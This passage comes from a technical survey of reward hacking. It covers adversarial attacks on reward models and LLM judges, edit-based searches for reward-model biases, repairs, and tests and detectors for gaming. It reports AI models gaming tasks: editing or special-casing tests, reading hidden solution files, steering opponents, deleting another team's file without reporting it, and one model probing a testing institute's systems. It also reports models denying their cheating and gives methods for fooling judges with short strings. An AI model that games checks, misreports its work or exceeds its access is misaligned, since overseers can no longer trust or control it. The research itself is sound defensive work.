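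A tester can use these results to help an attacker find more exploits. Prompts that the starting model usually fails work better than ones it can answer. Fine-tuning the attacker on a few known exploits helps it find them, and TOMPA's shuffling similarly helps it find nonsense. Blocking each exploit the attacker finds and running the attack again can reveal others. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern a policy had exploited first, the policy exploited another one only 10 to 20 steps later than in the original run.

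### Transfer between reward models

Bukharin and colleagues found little sign that exploits for one reward model work on others. Attacks showed some weak transfer involving the Skywork model, but none between the two Nemotron models. A tester may therefore be unable to build one collection of exploits and reuse it on every reward model.

Short, generic replies transfer better across models. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten, such as "Solution", on many judge models. The judges accepted them as correct answers up to 80 percent of the time. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) used an automated search to find short strings that make a judge answer "yes" instead of "no". Strings found on a 3-billion-parameter judge also worked on a 70-billion-parameter reward model that scores replies from 1 to 5. It gave them at least 4 points 81 percent of the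 time, compared with 38 percent for ordinary bad replies.

Transfer still depends heavily on the target. Li and colleagues tried their strings on four judges built specially for grading. On three sets of maths problems, one judge accepted at least one string for over 96 percent of the wrong answers tested, while another accepted almost none. But a different kind of string, which imitated chat formatting, fooled the second judge 32 percent of the time on one of these sets. Running an old collection of exploits is therefore a quick first test, but testers still need to develop an attack against the specific reward model if it passes.

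Training an attacker to exploit one task can also make it exploit others more often. In the ARA experiments, training an attacker only on code gaming raised its rate of sycophancy from 36 to 59 percent. Detectors trained on sycophancy worked fairly well on length exploits, and vice versa, but detectors transferred between either of these and code gaming did only slightly better than guessing.

### Retraining on the finds

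Leike and colleagues proposed using the discovered failures to repair the reward model. Adv-RM does this without human labels by pairing each exploit with an above-average ordinary reply and marking the ordinary reply as better. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, possibly because the attacker's examples were too similar.

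REFORM's repairs increased the training data by about 10 percent and improved robustness by 35 to 45 percent on average. The robustness tests included misspellings, repetition and added length. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell by 0.6 points on one data set and 1.7 on the other, which is within the noise for 512 pairs. Pathmanathan and Huang retrained the model from scratch on all the data. When they instead fine-tuned the existing model on the failures alone, its accuracy fell from 69 to 52 percent, barely better than guessing.

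If an attack fails when repeated after a repair, the repair works against that attacker, but others may still succeed. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the most vulnerable of their specialised judges on attack strings they had found. The judge stopped accepting strings like those it had trained on, but still accepted strings from other model families about 32 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent before. The variety of the training strings mattered more than their number. When the researchers sorted the strings into nine types, according to how they seemed to work, and trained on a balanced mixture, the rate fell to 10 percent, and to 12 percent on nearly 4,000 newly discovered strings.

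Policies can also find new exploits after known ones are fixed. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) retrained a reward model on about 15,000 new preference pairs that targeted exploits found during training. A policy trained against the new reward model also hacked it, mostly in different ways.

A repair can still be enough for a particular use. When Li and colleagues trained policies on two sets of maths problems with an unrepaired judge, 8 of 20 runs collapsed because the policy learned to exploit the judge, while none collapsed with the repaired judge. A tester can find out whether a repair removed a flaw or moved it by training a fresh attacker against the new reward model, preferably with a different method, and comparing its exploits with the old ones.

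### Choosing a method

The computing time an attack needs depends mainly on how many models the tester has to train. Bukharin and colleagues' attacker took about 192 hours of computing on A100 GPUs. Two rounds of attack and repair, followed by training the final policy, took 672 hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

| Method | Access needed | Budget | Best suited to | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
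| Adv-RM | Scores from the target and a second reward model | One reinforcement learning run per attack | Flaws specific to one reward model | Flaws that both models share |
| ARA | The target's activations and its preference data | An attacker and a detector trained together, with many settings to tune | Plausible replies, such as flattery, padding and gamed tests | Flaws in the preference data |
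| TOMPA | Scores only | One reinforcement learning run | High-scoring gibberish | Exploits that depend on readable text |
| REFORM | Scores for partial replies, and preference data | Two fine-tuned policies and about five scores per token, with no reinforcement learning | Small variations on ordinary replies, including good ones that score too low | Exploits that need unlikely tokens |

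## Proposing flaws in words and testing them by controlled edits

A tester can start from a description of a possible flaw, such as "triple spaces between words", and measure whether adding it to replies raises the scores a reward model gives them. One description covers a very large number of replies. If the flaw is real, designers already know what it is, so they can check for it on new prompts and write training examples against it. A trained attacker also produces replies that fool the reward model, but a person still has to work out what those replies have in common.

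Descriptions are also much quicker to search than strings, because a language model can read some scored replies and list a few hundred plausible flaws. But this search finds only flaws that a model can put into words.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) built a search of this kind in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* and ran it on Skywork-V2-8B, which ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time.

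### Measuring a flaw with edited pairs

Simply comparing existing replies with and without a feature can mislead. Replies with lists may also be longer and better organised, so a higher average score doesn't show that the lists caused it. Wang and colleagues use counterfactual pairs, which are two replies to the same prompt that differ, as far as possible, only in the feature. To make a pair, a language model adds the feature to an existing reply, changing as little else as possible.

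For a feature $A$, the reward model's bias is the average difference in score within the pairs:

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y_{\text{with}}) - r(x, y_{\text{without}})\right].$$

$J(A)$ is the share of pairs in which a judge model, here Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the reply with the feature, counting ties as half. The feature is a bias if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$, meaning that it raises the score but the judge more often prefers the reply without it.

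The two measures can be put on a similar scale because Skywork-V2-8B is a Bradley–Terry model. If one reply scores $d$ points higher than another, the model predicts a $1/(1+e^{-d})$ chance that people prefer it. A lead of 1.2 points corresponds to a 77 percent chance.

Both measures depend on the prompts. On a broad mixture of prompts, adding a list changed the average score by only 0.02 points, but on requests for how-to guides it raised the score by 2.3. Wang and colleagues therefore searched 20 topics separately.

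### The search, step by step

For each topic, the search works as follows:

1. Language models write prompts on the topic. Six open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, reply to them, and the reward model scores the replies.
2. A language model reads several scored replies to the same prompt and proposes features that might explain the scores. The researchers reverse the scores first and ask which features are more common in the low-scoring replies. This prompts the model to look for faults, but the faults it names come from replies that the reward model actually scored highly. After merging similar proposals, the search keeps 64 candidates.
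3. GPT-5 mini edits each feature into a batch of replies, and the researchers measure $R(A)$ and $J(A)$.
4. The search drops some of the worst candidates on each measure and keeps the 16 closest to the Pareto frontier. A candidate is on this frontier if no other candidate beats it on both measures.
5. A language model writes four variations on each survivor, and these go back to step 3 along with the survivors. After five rounds of measurement, ten candidates remain.
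6. The researchers test these ten on new prompts, with edits by three models from different companies.

The frontier retains different kinds of flaw. A candidate with $R = 2$ and $J = 0.4$ and another with $R = 1$ and $J = 0.1$ are both on it, because each beats the other on one measure. A third with $R = 0.8$ and $J = 0.3$ is not, because the second has a higher $R$ and a lower $J$.

The last step needs a correction for the number of tests. If none of the ten candidates had a real effect, testing each at the usual 5 percent level would give at least one false alarm about 40 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of candidates, so each of the ten needed an uncorrected p-value below 0.005. They then removed duplicates and any features that people wouldn't consider undesirable.

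### Flaws in a leading reward model

Seventeen candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics, reached a final test on prompts the search had never used. Ten were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge, at a stricter level of 1 percent. The table shows five of the ten, with the range across the three editing models.

| Added feature | Topic of the prompts | Change in score | Judge prefers it |
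|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Opinions on politics | +1.0 to +1.3 | 2% |
| Claim to learn continuously from interactions | The model's consciousness | +0.6 to +1.0 | 11–12% |
| Uncited quotation from a named official or agency | Made-up events | +1.1 to +1.3 | 8–18% |
| Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | +2.5 to +3.2 | 17–26% |
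| Common mistakes that get people caught | Help with unethical behaviour | +0.1 to +1.9 | 21–57% |

The quotations led the researchers to write their own description of a broader flaw, in which the reply invents specific, plausible details about an event that never happened. This flaw raised the score by 2.5 points on average, which corresponds to a 93 percent chance that people would prefer the reply, but the judge preferred it only 16 percent of the time. A description that the search returns may therefore be a special case of a broader flaw, so it is worth trying more general versions by hand.

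One of the sampled replies contained a typo, so the first proposal was about typos. The search then reached triple spaces by mutating that proposal.

| Round | Feature | $R(A)$ | $J(A)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 0.03 |

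The first two features lowered the score, so a search that kept only candidates with a positive $R(A)$ would have dropped them and never reached the third. Wang and colleagues' search drops at most 40 percent of candidates for a low $R(A)$ in each round, so these two stayed in.

When the researchers tried triple spaces on all 20 topics, the average score rose on 13 and fell on 7. It rose by 2.4 points on conspiracy theories and fell by 3.7 on drafts of workplace emails. The average change across all topics was only 0.07 points, so a tester who pooled them would have seen almost no effect.

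None of the ordinary replies on politics had triple spaces, so a policy trained against this reward model may never produce them. The claim to learn continuously is a more realistic worry, because 10 percent of the sampled replies already made it. Suppose the claim adds 0.8 points to any reply, and training uses a divergence penalty of $\beta = 0.5$. The policy that maximises the penalised reward multiplies the odds of the claim by $e^{0.8/0.5} \approx 5$, which raises its frequency from 10 to 36 percent of replies.

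### What the search can miss

The successive rounds seem to help. Wang and colleagues compared their five-round search with a three-round version and a best-of-N version that proposed all 320 candidates at once. The five-round search found the strongest and most varied flaws, and the best-of-N version did worst. But they ran each version only once, and only six topics produced any flaws to compare, so the ranking could change with more runs.

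They also planted three known flaws to see whether the first step would propose them. These were opening with a word like "Sure", using section headers and using bulleted lists. The proposing model often found a planted flaw even when random noise in the scores was much larger than the flaw's effect. The feature's frequency mattered more than the noise, and the model did best when the feature was neither rare nor nearly universal among the sampled replies. The success rates are rough because each setting had only ten attempts.

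A feature that no sampled reply contains can enter the search only through mutation, as the triple spaces did. A tester can bring in more features by sampling from more varied models, or by adding replies from a trained attacker to the ones the proposing model reads.

Some flaws would be hard to find at any sample size. The high-scoring gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found, for example, has no obvious description that a second model could use to write more of it. Wang and colleagues found nothing on 13 of the 20 topics, so flaws may remain there, although they think it unlikely that they missed any obvious and pervasive flaw.

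### Edits that change too much

The measure $R(A)$ can mislead when an edit changes more than one feature of a reply. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the original reply is "I can't help with that," and the edited version adds a 13-word sentence suggesting a mental health professional. The score might rise because of the suggestion, or because the reply is longer and less curt. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length to the refusal would help separate these explanations.

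Wang and colleagues checked their edits by asking GPT-5 mini to rate how minimal they were. It gave 9 or 10 out of 10 to at least 95 percent of each editing model's rewrites. However, GPT-5 mini was also one of the three editors, so it rated some of its own edits. The editors' results also sometimes differed sharply. Writing TikTok ideas as long, multi-sentence bullets, a candidate that failed the final test, raised the score by 6.4 points when GPT-5 mini made the edits, but by 0.3 and 1.0 when the other two did.

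The test required an effect with at least two of the three editors, but it applied this rule to the reward model and the judge separately. Two of the ten significant flaws therefore passed even though only GPT-5 mini's edits clearly both raised the score and drew the judge's disapproval. One was the list of mistakes that get people caught, and the other was encouraging conspiracy theorists to gather evidence. For both, Claude Haiku's edits raised the score without clear disapproval from the judge, while Grok's edits drew disapproval but barely changed the score. These two findings are less secure than the other eight, especially since GPT-5 mini also made all the edits during the search, which favours features that its edits happen to show well.

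*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues) corrects for the side effects of editing by rewriting twice. Suppose the editing model always polishes the prose, which adds 0.8 points, and the feature adds 0.5. The edited reply then scores 1.3 points higher than the original. If the model edits the feature back out, the new version is polished too, so the difference between the two edited versions is 0.5. This works as long as the second edit adds no further polish.

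### Disagreement with the judge

The search only finds features on which two models disagree, and sometimes the judge is wrong. One of the ten flaws was telling a distressed person about professional support, which isn't obviously bad advice. Another was giving people who ask for help with unethical behaviour a checklist for reporting it to the platform or the police, which some designers might want. Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little, because they think people would clearly not want the ten flaws. That is convincing for triple spaces and invented quotations but less so for the two flaws above, so someone should read a sample of pairs before designers train a preference away.

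The search also discards any flaw that the judge shares, such as overrating flattery, because $J(A)$ is then above 0.5.

### Separating format from content

Edits can also test whether a rise in scores during training is genuine. The revised version of *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) introduces the Evaluator Stress Test, which uses controlled changes to separate an evaluator's sensitivity to format from its sensitivity to content. Suppose a model's replies gain 3 points over training. If removing headings and bold type lowers the score by 2 points without changing the meaning, most of the gain came from formatting. Tiwari and colleagues used the same reasoning when they reworded maths solutions.

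The revised paper reports that the stress test has 78.4 percent precision (the share of flagged cases that are gaming) and 81.7 percent recall (the share of gaming cases that it flags). The first version, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, gave the same figures for a different method, which used six detectors to monitor reinforcement learning runs for signs such as sudden jumps in reward. Those detectors were checked on 2,156 episodes that experts had labelled, and two of them compared the proxy with the true reward, which a tester often can't measure. Two separate methods are unlikely to match to the decimal, so the figures probably come from the original experiment and are weak evidence of how well edits to text detect gaming.

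### Searching for flaws in judges

*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar search to language models that act as judges. The search starts from seven known biases. A larger "teacher" model edits the worse answer in each pair to add one of these biases, and the judge picks a winner. When the judge picks wrongly, it has to explain its choice and then elaborate on the explanation. The teacher reads these explanations and names new biases, which join the list for the next round.

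The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven judges. Adding the features the judges favored to wrong answers on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with objectively correct labels, raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average.

These counts are probably too high. Lai and colleagues accepted a bias if it raised the error rate at all, and an edit with no real effect would do that about half the time by chance. The smallest judge had the most biases, 48, and it was already wrong on 48.6 percent of the original pairs, which is close to guessing. The 6.9-point average is also inflated because it includes only the biases that passed.

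The edits also made the answers longer. On a second benchmark, they raised two judges' error rates by about 21 points, but by only 2.2 points after the researchers cut the edited answers back to their original length. The researchers conclude that length isn't the key cause, but it could explain most of the effect. Cutting an answer may also remove the part that contains the bias, so length's share is uncertain.

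Biases found in a small judge can still be useful for testing larger ones. Lai and colleagues used ten biases from the smallest judge to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. GPT-4o misjudged 74.7 percent of the new benchmark's pairs, and the average error rate of five strong models was 25.9 percentage points higher than on JudgeBench. Part of that increase comes from selection, because the benchmark kept only pairs that another model, Qwen3-32B, had misjudged.

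### Training a model to explain scores

Wang and colleagues run a new search for each topic. *REWARDEXPLAINER* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a reusable model that reads two scored replies and proposes features that explain the difference in their scores. Each explanation then faces two tests. Adding the feature to the lower-scoring reply should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring reply should lower that reply's score. Explanations that pass both tests become preferred examples for further training.

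On one reward model, 48 percent of explanations from the best explainer passed both tests, compared with 36 percent from GPT-4o. More than half of even the best explainer's failed at least one test, so testers have to check each explanation with edits before relying on it.

From 50 pairs of replies, He and colleagues identified six features that could let a model game the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, including padding, repeating the user's details, and adding precise-looking ranges of uncertainty. The researchers then edited these features into the worse replies in a set of human preferences and retrained the reward model to keep ranking them lower. Its accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 78.7 percent. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2 percent, so the targeted edits account for about 2.5 points of the gain. For a newer Skywork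 model, which started at 76.9 percent, the targeted edits added only 0.4 points over ordinary data.

### Known flaws that persist

A tester should include well-known flaws among the candidates, because new reward models often still have them. One reason is that designers build reward models on existing language models, whose biases they can inherit. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found such inherited biases in ten leading open reward models.

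Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one that Wang and colleagues searched. To test for length bias, they gave each model school maths problems with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a correct answer rewritten to nearly three times the length. An older model favoured the long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, had the opposite flaw and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Edits should therefore test for both a preference for length and a penalty on it, since a search for features that raise the score would miss the penalty.

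All five models also penalised expressions of doubt. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percent on average. Among wrong answers, the models gave higher scores to the confident ones. Training a policy on such scores would reward it for sounding certain whether or not it is right.

Edited pairs can supply a repair as well as a test. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's activations over replies with a feature and over replies without it, and took the direction $p$ from one average to the other, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from the activations $h$ of every reply before the model computed its score:

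$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

After this, replies can't differ along $p$, so the feature can't affect the score through $p$. The method needs few examples and no retraining. It reduced the biases about length, doubt and answer order without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2.

Removing a single direction didn't work well for sycophancy or for a preference for the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues suggest that such features are entangled with real quality and with one another in the preference data, so removing one direction tends to redirect the bias instead of eliminating it.

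## Testing trained models for gaming

A flaw in a proxy does harm only if a model trained on that proxy learns to exploit the flaw, so testers also have to examine the trained model. They usually give the model tasks on which it could cheat and count how often it does. This requires a reference judgement that works on a long series of actions, because a final answer reached by cheating can look the same as an honest one.

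### Planted exploits

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, hid exploits in text-based games and automatically recorded whenever a model used one. A program passes every action from the model to the game. The model can play normally, but it can also list, read, write and decrypt files in a simulated file system. Because the program handles every action, it can detect an exploit without a human reviewer or a judge model.

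The researchers planted four kinds of exploit:

- A file with the solution, such as the target word in Wordle, a game of guessing a five-letter word. Reading the file counts as a hack.
- A bug in the game's source code, which the model can read. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, the bug lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one.
- A file with the opponent's private instructions, in two-player games.
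- A file whose text the opponent sees on every turn, so that a model can write to it and steer the opponent.

Twelve models played 21 games. Each model played each game 15 times, in five series of three, and remembered its earlier plays within a series. The table gives the share of series with at least one hack, for five of the models.

| Model | Read solution | Used bug | Read opponent's instructions | Wrote to opponent | Average |
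|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 3% | 3% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 8% | 34% | 31% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 6% | 25.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56% | 32% | 26% | 0% | 28.5% |
| All twelve models | 13% | 35% | 18% | 4% | 17.2% |

A model's rate on one exploit is a poor predictor of its rate on another. Of all the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro used bugs least often but wrote to its opponent most often. Small differences in the table mean little, because only five games had bugs, with five series per game. GPT-5.4's 28 percent is 7 of 25 series, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's 36 percent is 9 of 25.

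Roth and colleagues also tested five models under different conditions. Most hacked more as the puzzles got harder, so a tester should include tasks that the model often fails. Explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the rate for every model, but some hacking remained. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost made little difference, and the Claude and Gemini models even hacked less.

Memory mattered more. When models played ten Wordle games in a row, they often played several before their first hack, then almost always hacked again. A test of a single game would miss many of these cases. Roth and colleagues take the repetition as evidence that the hacks are deliberate. It does make accidents unlikely, but a model that has found the file once also needs less effort to open it again.

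The automatic record shows that a model triggered an exploit, but not why. The instructions for the games didn't forbid reading other files, so a model might open one while exploring. A weak model might put a large disk on a small one by mistake, which could partly explain why bugs had the highest average rate. Reading a solution also isn't specification gaming if the model never uses it. A tester could separately count the games in which the model's next moves depended on what it had read.

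A tester can measure both whether a model can find exploits and whether it chooses to use them by running the same tasks with and without a request to look for exploits. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes this comparison on coding problems for two open models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, that had been fine-tuned on examples of exploits. On 13 kinds of exploit absent from the fine-tuning data, each model found about 35 percent when asked to look. Without the request, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25 percent of cases, while Qwen's rate fell below 5 percent.

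### Tasks with no honest solution

Testers can avoid much of the argument about what counts as a hack by using tasks that can't be passed honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes programming tasks from two public benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, and changes the tests so that they conflict with the written description. A model that follows the description must fail, so the pass rate measures how often the model cheats.

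One version changes the expected answer in a single test. If a function should return 4 for some input, the test might now require 5, and a model can pass by adding a special case for that input. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks in this version. Another version keeps the correct test and adds a contradictory one, so the function has to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. No ordinary function can do that, so to pass, a model has to edit the tests, make the function count how often it has run, or return an object that compares as equal to anything.

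The tasks in this test offer no reward for honest work, so they measure behaviour under the strongest temptation. The high rate therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 cheats on three quarters of ordinary programming tasks. The result also depends on the instructions. If a description and a test disagree, a programmer might reasonably suspect that the description is out of date. The tester should say which one takes priority and give the model a way to report the conflict. Gabor and colleagues ran into the same difficulty by accident when nine of their problems turned out to have faulty tests. Agents hard-coded far more answers on those nine.

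Impossible tasks also occur in real work. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes one at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. The institute had misconfigured a cybersecurity task, which made it impossible to solve. The model being tested wrote code, ran it on an outside service on the open internet, and tried to use it to get into the institute's testing systems. This set off a security alert. The institute thinks the attempt might have worked against weaker defences.

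### Detecting gaming in recorded work

To check work that an agent has already done for gaming, a tester needs a detector that reads the agent's instructions, its written reasoning, the commands it ran and their output. Planted exploits and impossible tests don't help in this case.

A model's written reasoning often shows that it is gaming a task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave models multi-step tasks with shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from nearby metadata. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, 72 percent of hacking episodes in these tests included an explicit rationale. The models often presented the exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

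A judge model can read these records, but running a leading model on every one is expensive. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a classifier of about 14 million parameters on a laptop in 15 hours. They used Terminal-Wrench, a public collection of agents' records on command-line tasks. The classifier works in two stages:

1. A small neural network turns each record into a list of 128 numbers. Training pulls two lists together if the records agree on three facts and pushes them apart if they disagree. The facts are whether the agent received the reward, whether it hacked, and whether someone had told it to hack.
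2. A weighted sum of the 128 numbers gives the record a hack score.

The test used 690 records of tasks absent from training. The table compares the classifier with judge models. The ranking score is the chance that a detector scores a random hack higher than a random honest record.

| Detector | Input | Ranking score | Hacks caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | Full record | 0.95 | 83% |
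| Judge model | Full record | 0.95 | 71% |
| Small classifier | Without the reasoning | 0.62 | 9% |
| Classifier retrained without reasoning | Without the reasoning | 0.76 | 23% |
| Judge models (larger set of records) | Without the reasoning | 0.92 | 44% |

Belenky and colleagues roughly estimate that a judge model costs about a cent per record and the classifier about a ten-thousandth of a cent. At that price, a developer could run the classifier on every record during training, although most flags would still be false alarms if hacks were rare.

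The results are much worse without the agents' reasoning. The retrained classifier relied on commands such as searches for the checking script or for the word "secret". The hacks it missed consisted mostly of listing and reading files, which honest agents also do. Judge models' results worsened less when they were given only the actions, probably because these models can infer what a sequence of commands achieves.

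The classifier's high score on full records may also overstate how well it detects hacking. The example hacks came from agents that were asked to hack, and a language model then rewrote the agents' messages to remove references to that request. Only the hacks were rewritten, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the rewritten style as well as the hacking. A judge model that wasn't trained on these records would not have this advantage. A fairer test would use the same language model to rewrite the honest records too, or would use hacks that agents committed without being asked.

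### Scanning benchmarks before use

Detectors look for gaming after it happens, but a tester can also search the task and its grader for exploits before any model is scored or trained on them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes that this search matters more as models improve, because a model may already have learned to hack during training and a capable model can find loopholes that evaluators overlooked.

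Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, automated the search for exploitable flaws in benchmarks. They sorted the faults behind past incidents into eight recurring patterns and turned these into a checklist for benchmark designers. Their system, BenchJack, then uses coding agents to look for ways to score on a benchmark without doing its tasks. It found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks for AI agents and produced working exploits for all ten, with nearly perfect scores on nine.

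A high score on one of these nine benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of ability unless someone has checked how the model got it. Training a model on the same tasks would make the problem worse, because it would reward the exploits directly.

BenchJack resembles the attackers that researchers train against reward models, but it looks for faults in code and task design, which an agent can often understand by reading. The eight patterns it checks for are drawn from past incidents and may not cover a new kind of fault, so a clean scan is better evidence against those patterns than against other faults.

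A scan also doesn't measure how often an ordinary model would use an exploit. A tester can measure this by leaving a discovered exploit in place, running the models of interest, and recording every use. Detection is then automatic, as it is with a planted exploit, even though the flaw arose naturally.

### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published gaming rates for many of the latest models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that the company ran each variant five times. The test counts three kinds of behaviour: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was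 still using and finished without filing a report.

TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives the rates for the OpenAI and Anthropic models below, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the rates for the other two. The last column assumes that each model has 100 independent opportunities to cheat and cheats at its measured rate.

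| Model | Rate of reward hacking | Chance of at least one case in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 55% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 98% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Almost 100% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Almost 100% |

For GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance of avoiding a hack is 0.992 at each opportunity, so the chance of at least one hack is

$$1 - 0.992^{100} \approx 0.55.$$

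Gray Swan's report, as quoted by TechRadar, makes the same point: "The rate to aim for is very close to 0%". An agent can meet many such opportunities in an ordinary day's work.

Real opportunities aren't independent, and an average can hide where the hacks occur. A rate of 0.8 percent over 25 equally weighted scenarios could mean that a model cheats 0.8 percent of the time in each, or 20 percent of the time in one and never in the others. In the second case, a user whose work resembles that scenario would expect about 20 hacks in 100 attempts, and most other users would see none. Results for each scenario are therefore more useful than the average to anyone who knows what the model will be doing.

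Other tests give different results because they use other tasks and definitions. AISI looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of text, called a flag, while staying within set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, over 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 percent, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 percent. The Decoder adds that these rates are lower bounds, because the judge model that read the runs may have missed some cases. The three successive OpenAI models cheated at similar rates. GPT-6.2 Astra's much lower rate on Gray Swan's test may reflect a real improvement, but figures from two different tests can't establish that.

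### Looking for a learned objective

Counting hacks measures how often a model cheats in the situations tested. A tester may also want to know what the model has learned to pursue, because a model that aims for high scores in general could cheat in situations the tests don't cover.

Asking a model whether it cheated is the simplest method, but it doesn't work well. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, the models did not consistently acknowledge their attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said it was allowed. AISI thinks some of these answers could come from misunderstanding the rules, so a denial doesn't prove that the model lied.

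Anthropic tested more thorough methods on a model whose hidden objective its researchers had chosen. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when users would not want it. They first trained it on invented documents describing biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and to avoid revealing its objective. The model also exploited biases it knew only from the documents. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, since separate habits would not have extended to the new cases.

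Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies. The successful teams searched the training data and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can often interpret.

The experiment shows that an audit can uncover a hidden objective, but it was easier than most real audits in one respect. The training data contained documents about the biases the model exploited, so auditors could find the objective by searching the data for odd material. If a model learns to please its grader through ordinary reinforcement learning, nobody may have written the objective down.

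Researchers repeated the exercise on a version of Meta's Llama and found a similar difference between methods. Simple black-box methods, which use only prompts and replies, failed to reveal the objective, while a feature inside the model gave useful information about it. A tester without access to the weights is therefore at a serious disadvantage against a model that has learned to hide what it is doing.

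### Knowledge of the proxy as an early sign

An objective that develops during training may leave traces before the model acts on it. Beigi and colleagues trained a coding model on faulty tests, and it learned to answer their three questions about hacks before it began to hack persistently around step 164. Around step 27, it learned to judge whether a program solved the task. Around step 47, it learned to predict whether the program would pass the tests, and around step 103, to explain how a wrong program could pass.

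The model's reasoning also came to treat fewer hacks as correct solutions, falling from 82 percent of a fixed set at step 40 to 14 percent at step 200. By then, it acknowledged in 74 percent of cases that the output was wrong. Early in training, a model may therefore use an exploit while describing it as a proper solution, so searching its reasoning for admissions of cheating would find little. Later in training, direct questions also revealed more than the reasoning did, as about a third of the knowledge of exploits they drew out never appeared in the model's reasoning while it worked.

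Beigi and colleagues then copied the model at about step 180, when 40 percent of its solutions were hacks, and continued training each copy with a different reward. When they closed two of the three loopholes, the model switched to the remaining one, which soon accounted for 49 to 61 percent of its solutions. Its explanations of that loophole improved 12 to 17 steps before it began using it more often.

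Training on the complete tests cut the hack rate to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent, so a behavioural test would have shown a large improvement. Yet the model could still explain about as many of the hacks as before. When the researchers brought back the faulty tests, persistent hacking returned after 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. Closing a loophole and retraining can therefore leave a model that quickly resumes hacking if a similar loophole appears in later training.

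A good software engineer should be able to answer all three questions, and can know how to fool a faulty test without wanting to. The scores are a warning mainly when they rise during training on a proxy that might be faulty. Training on random rewards brought them back down, but this is hardly practical because the model learns nothing about the task from them.

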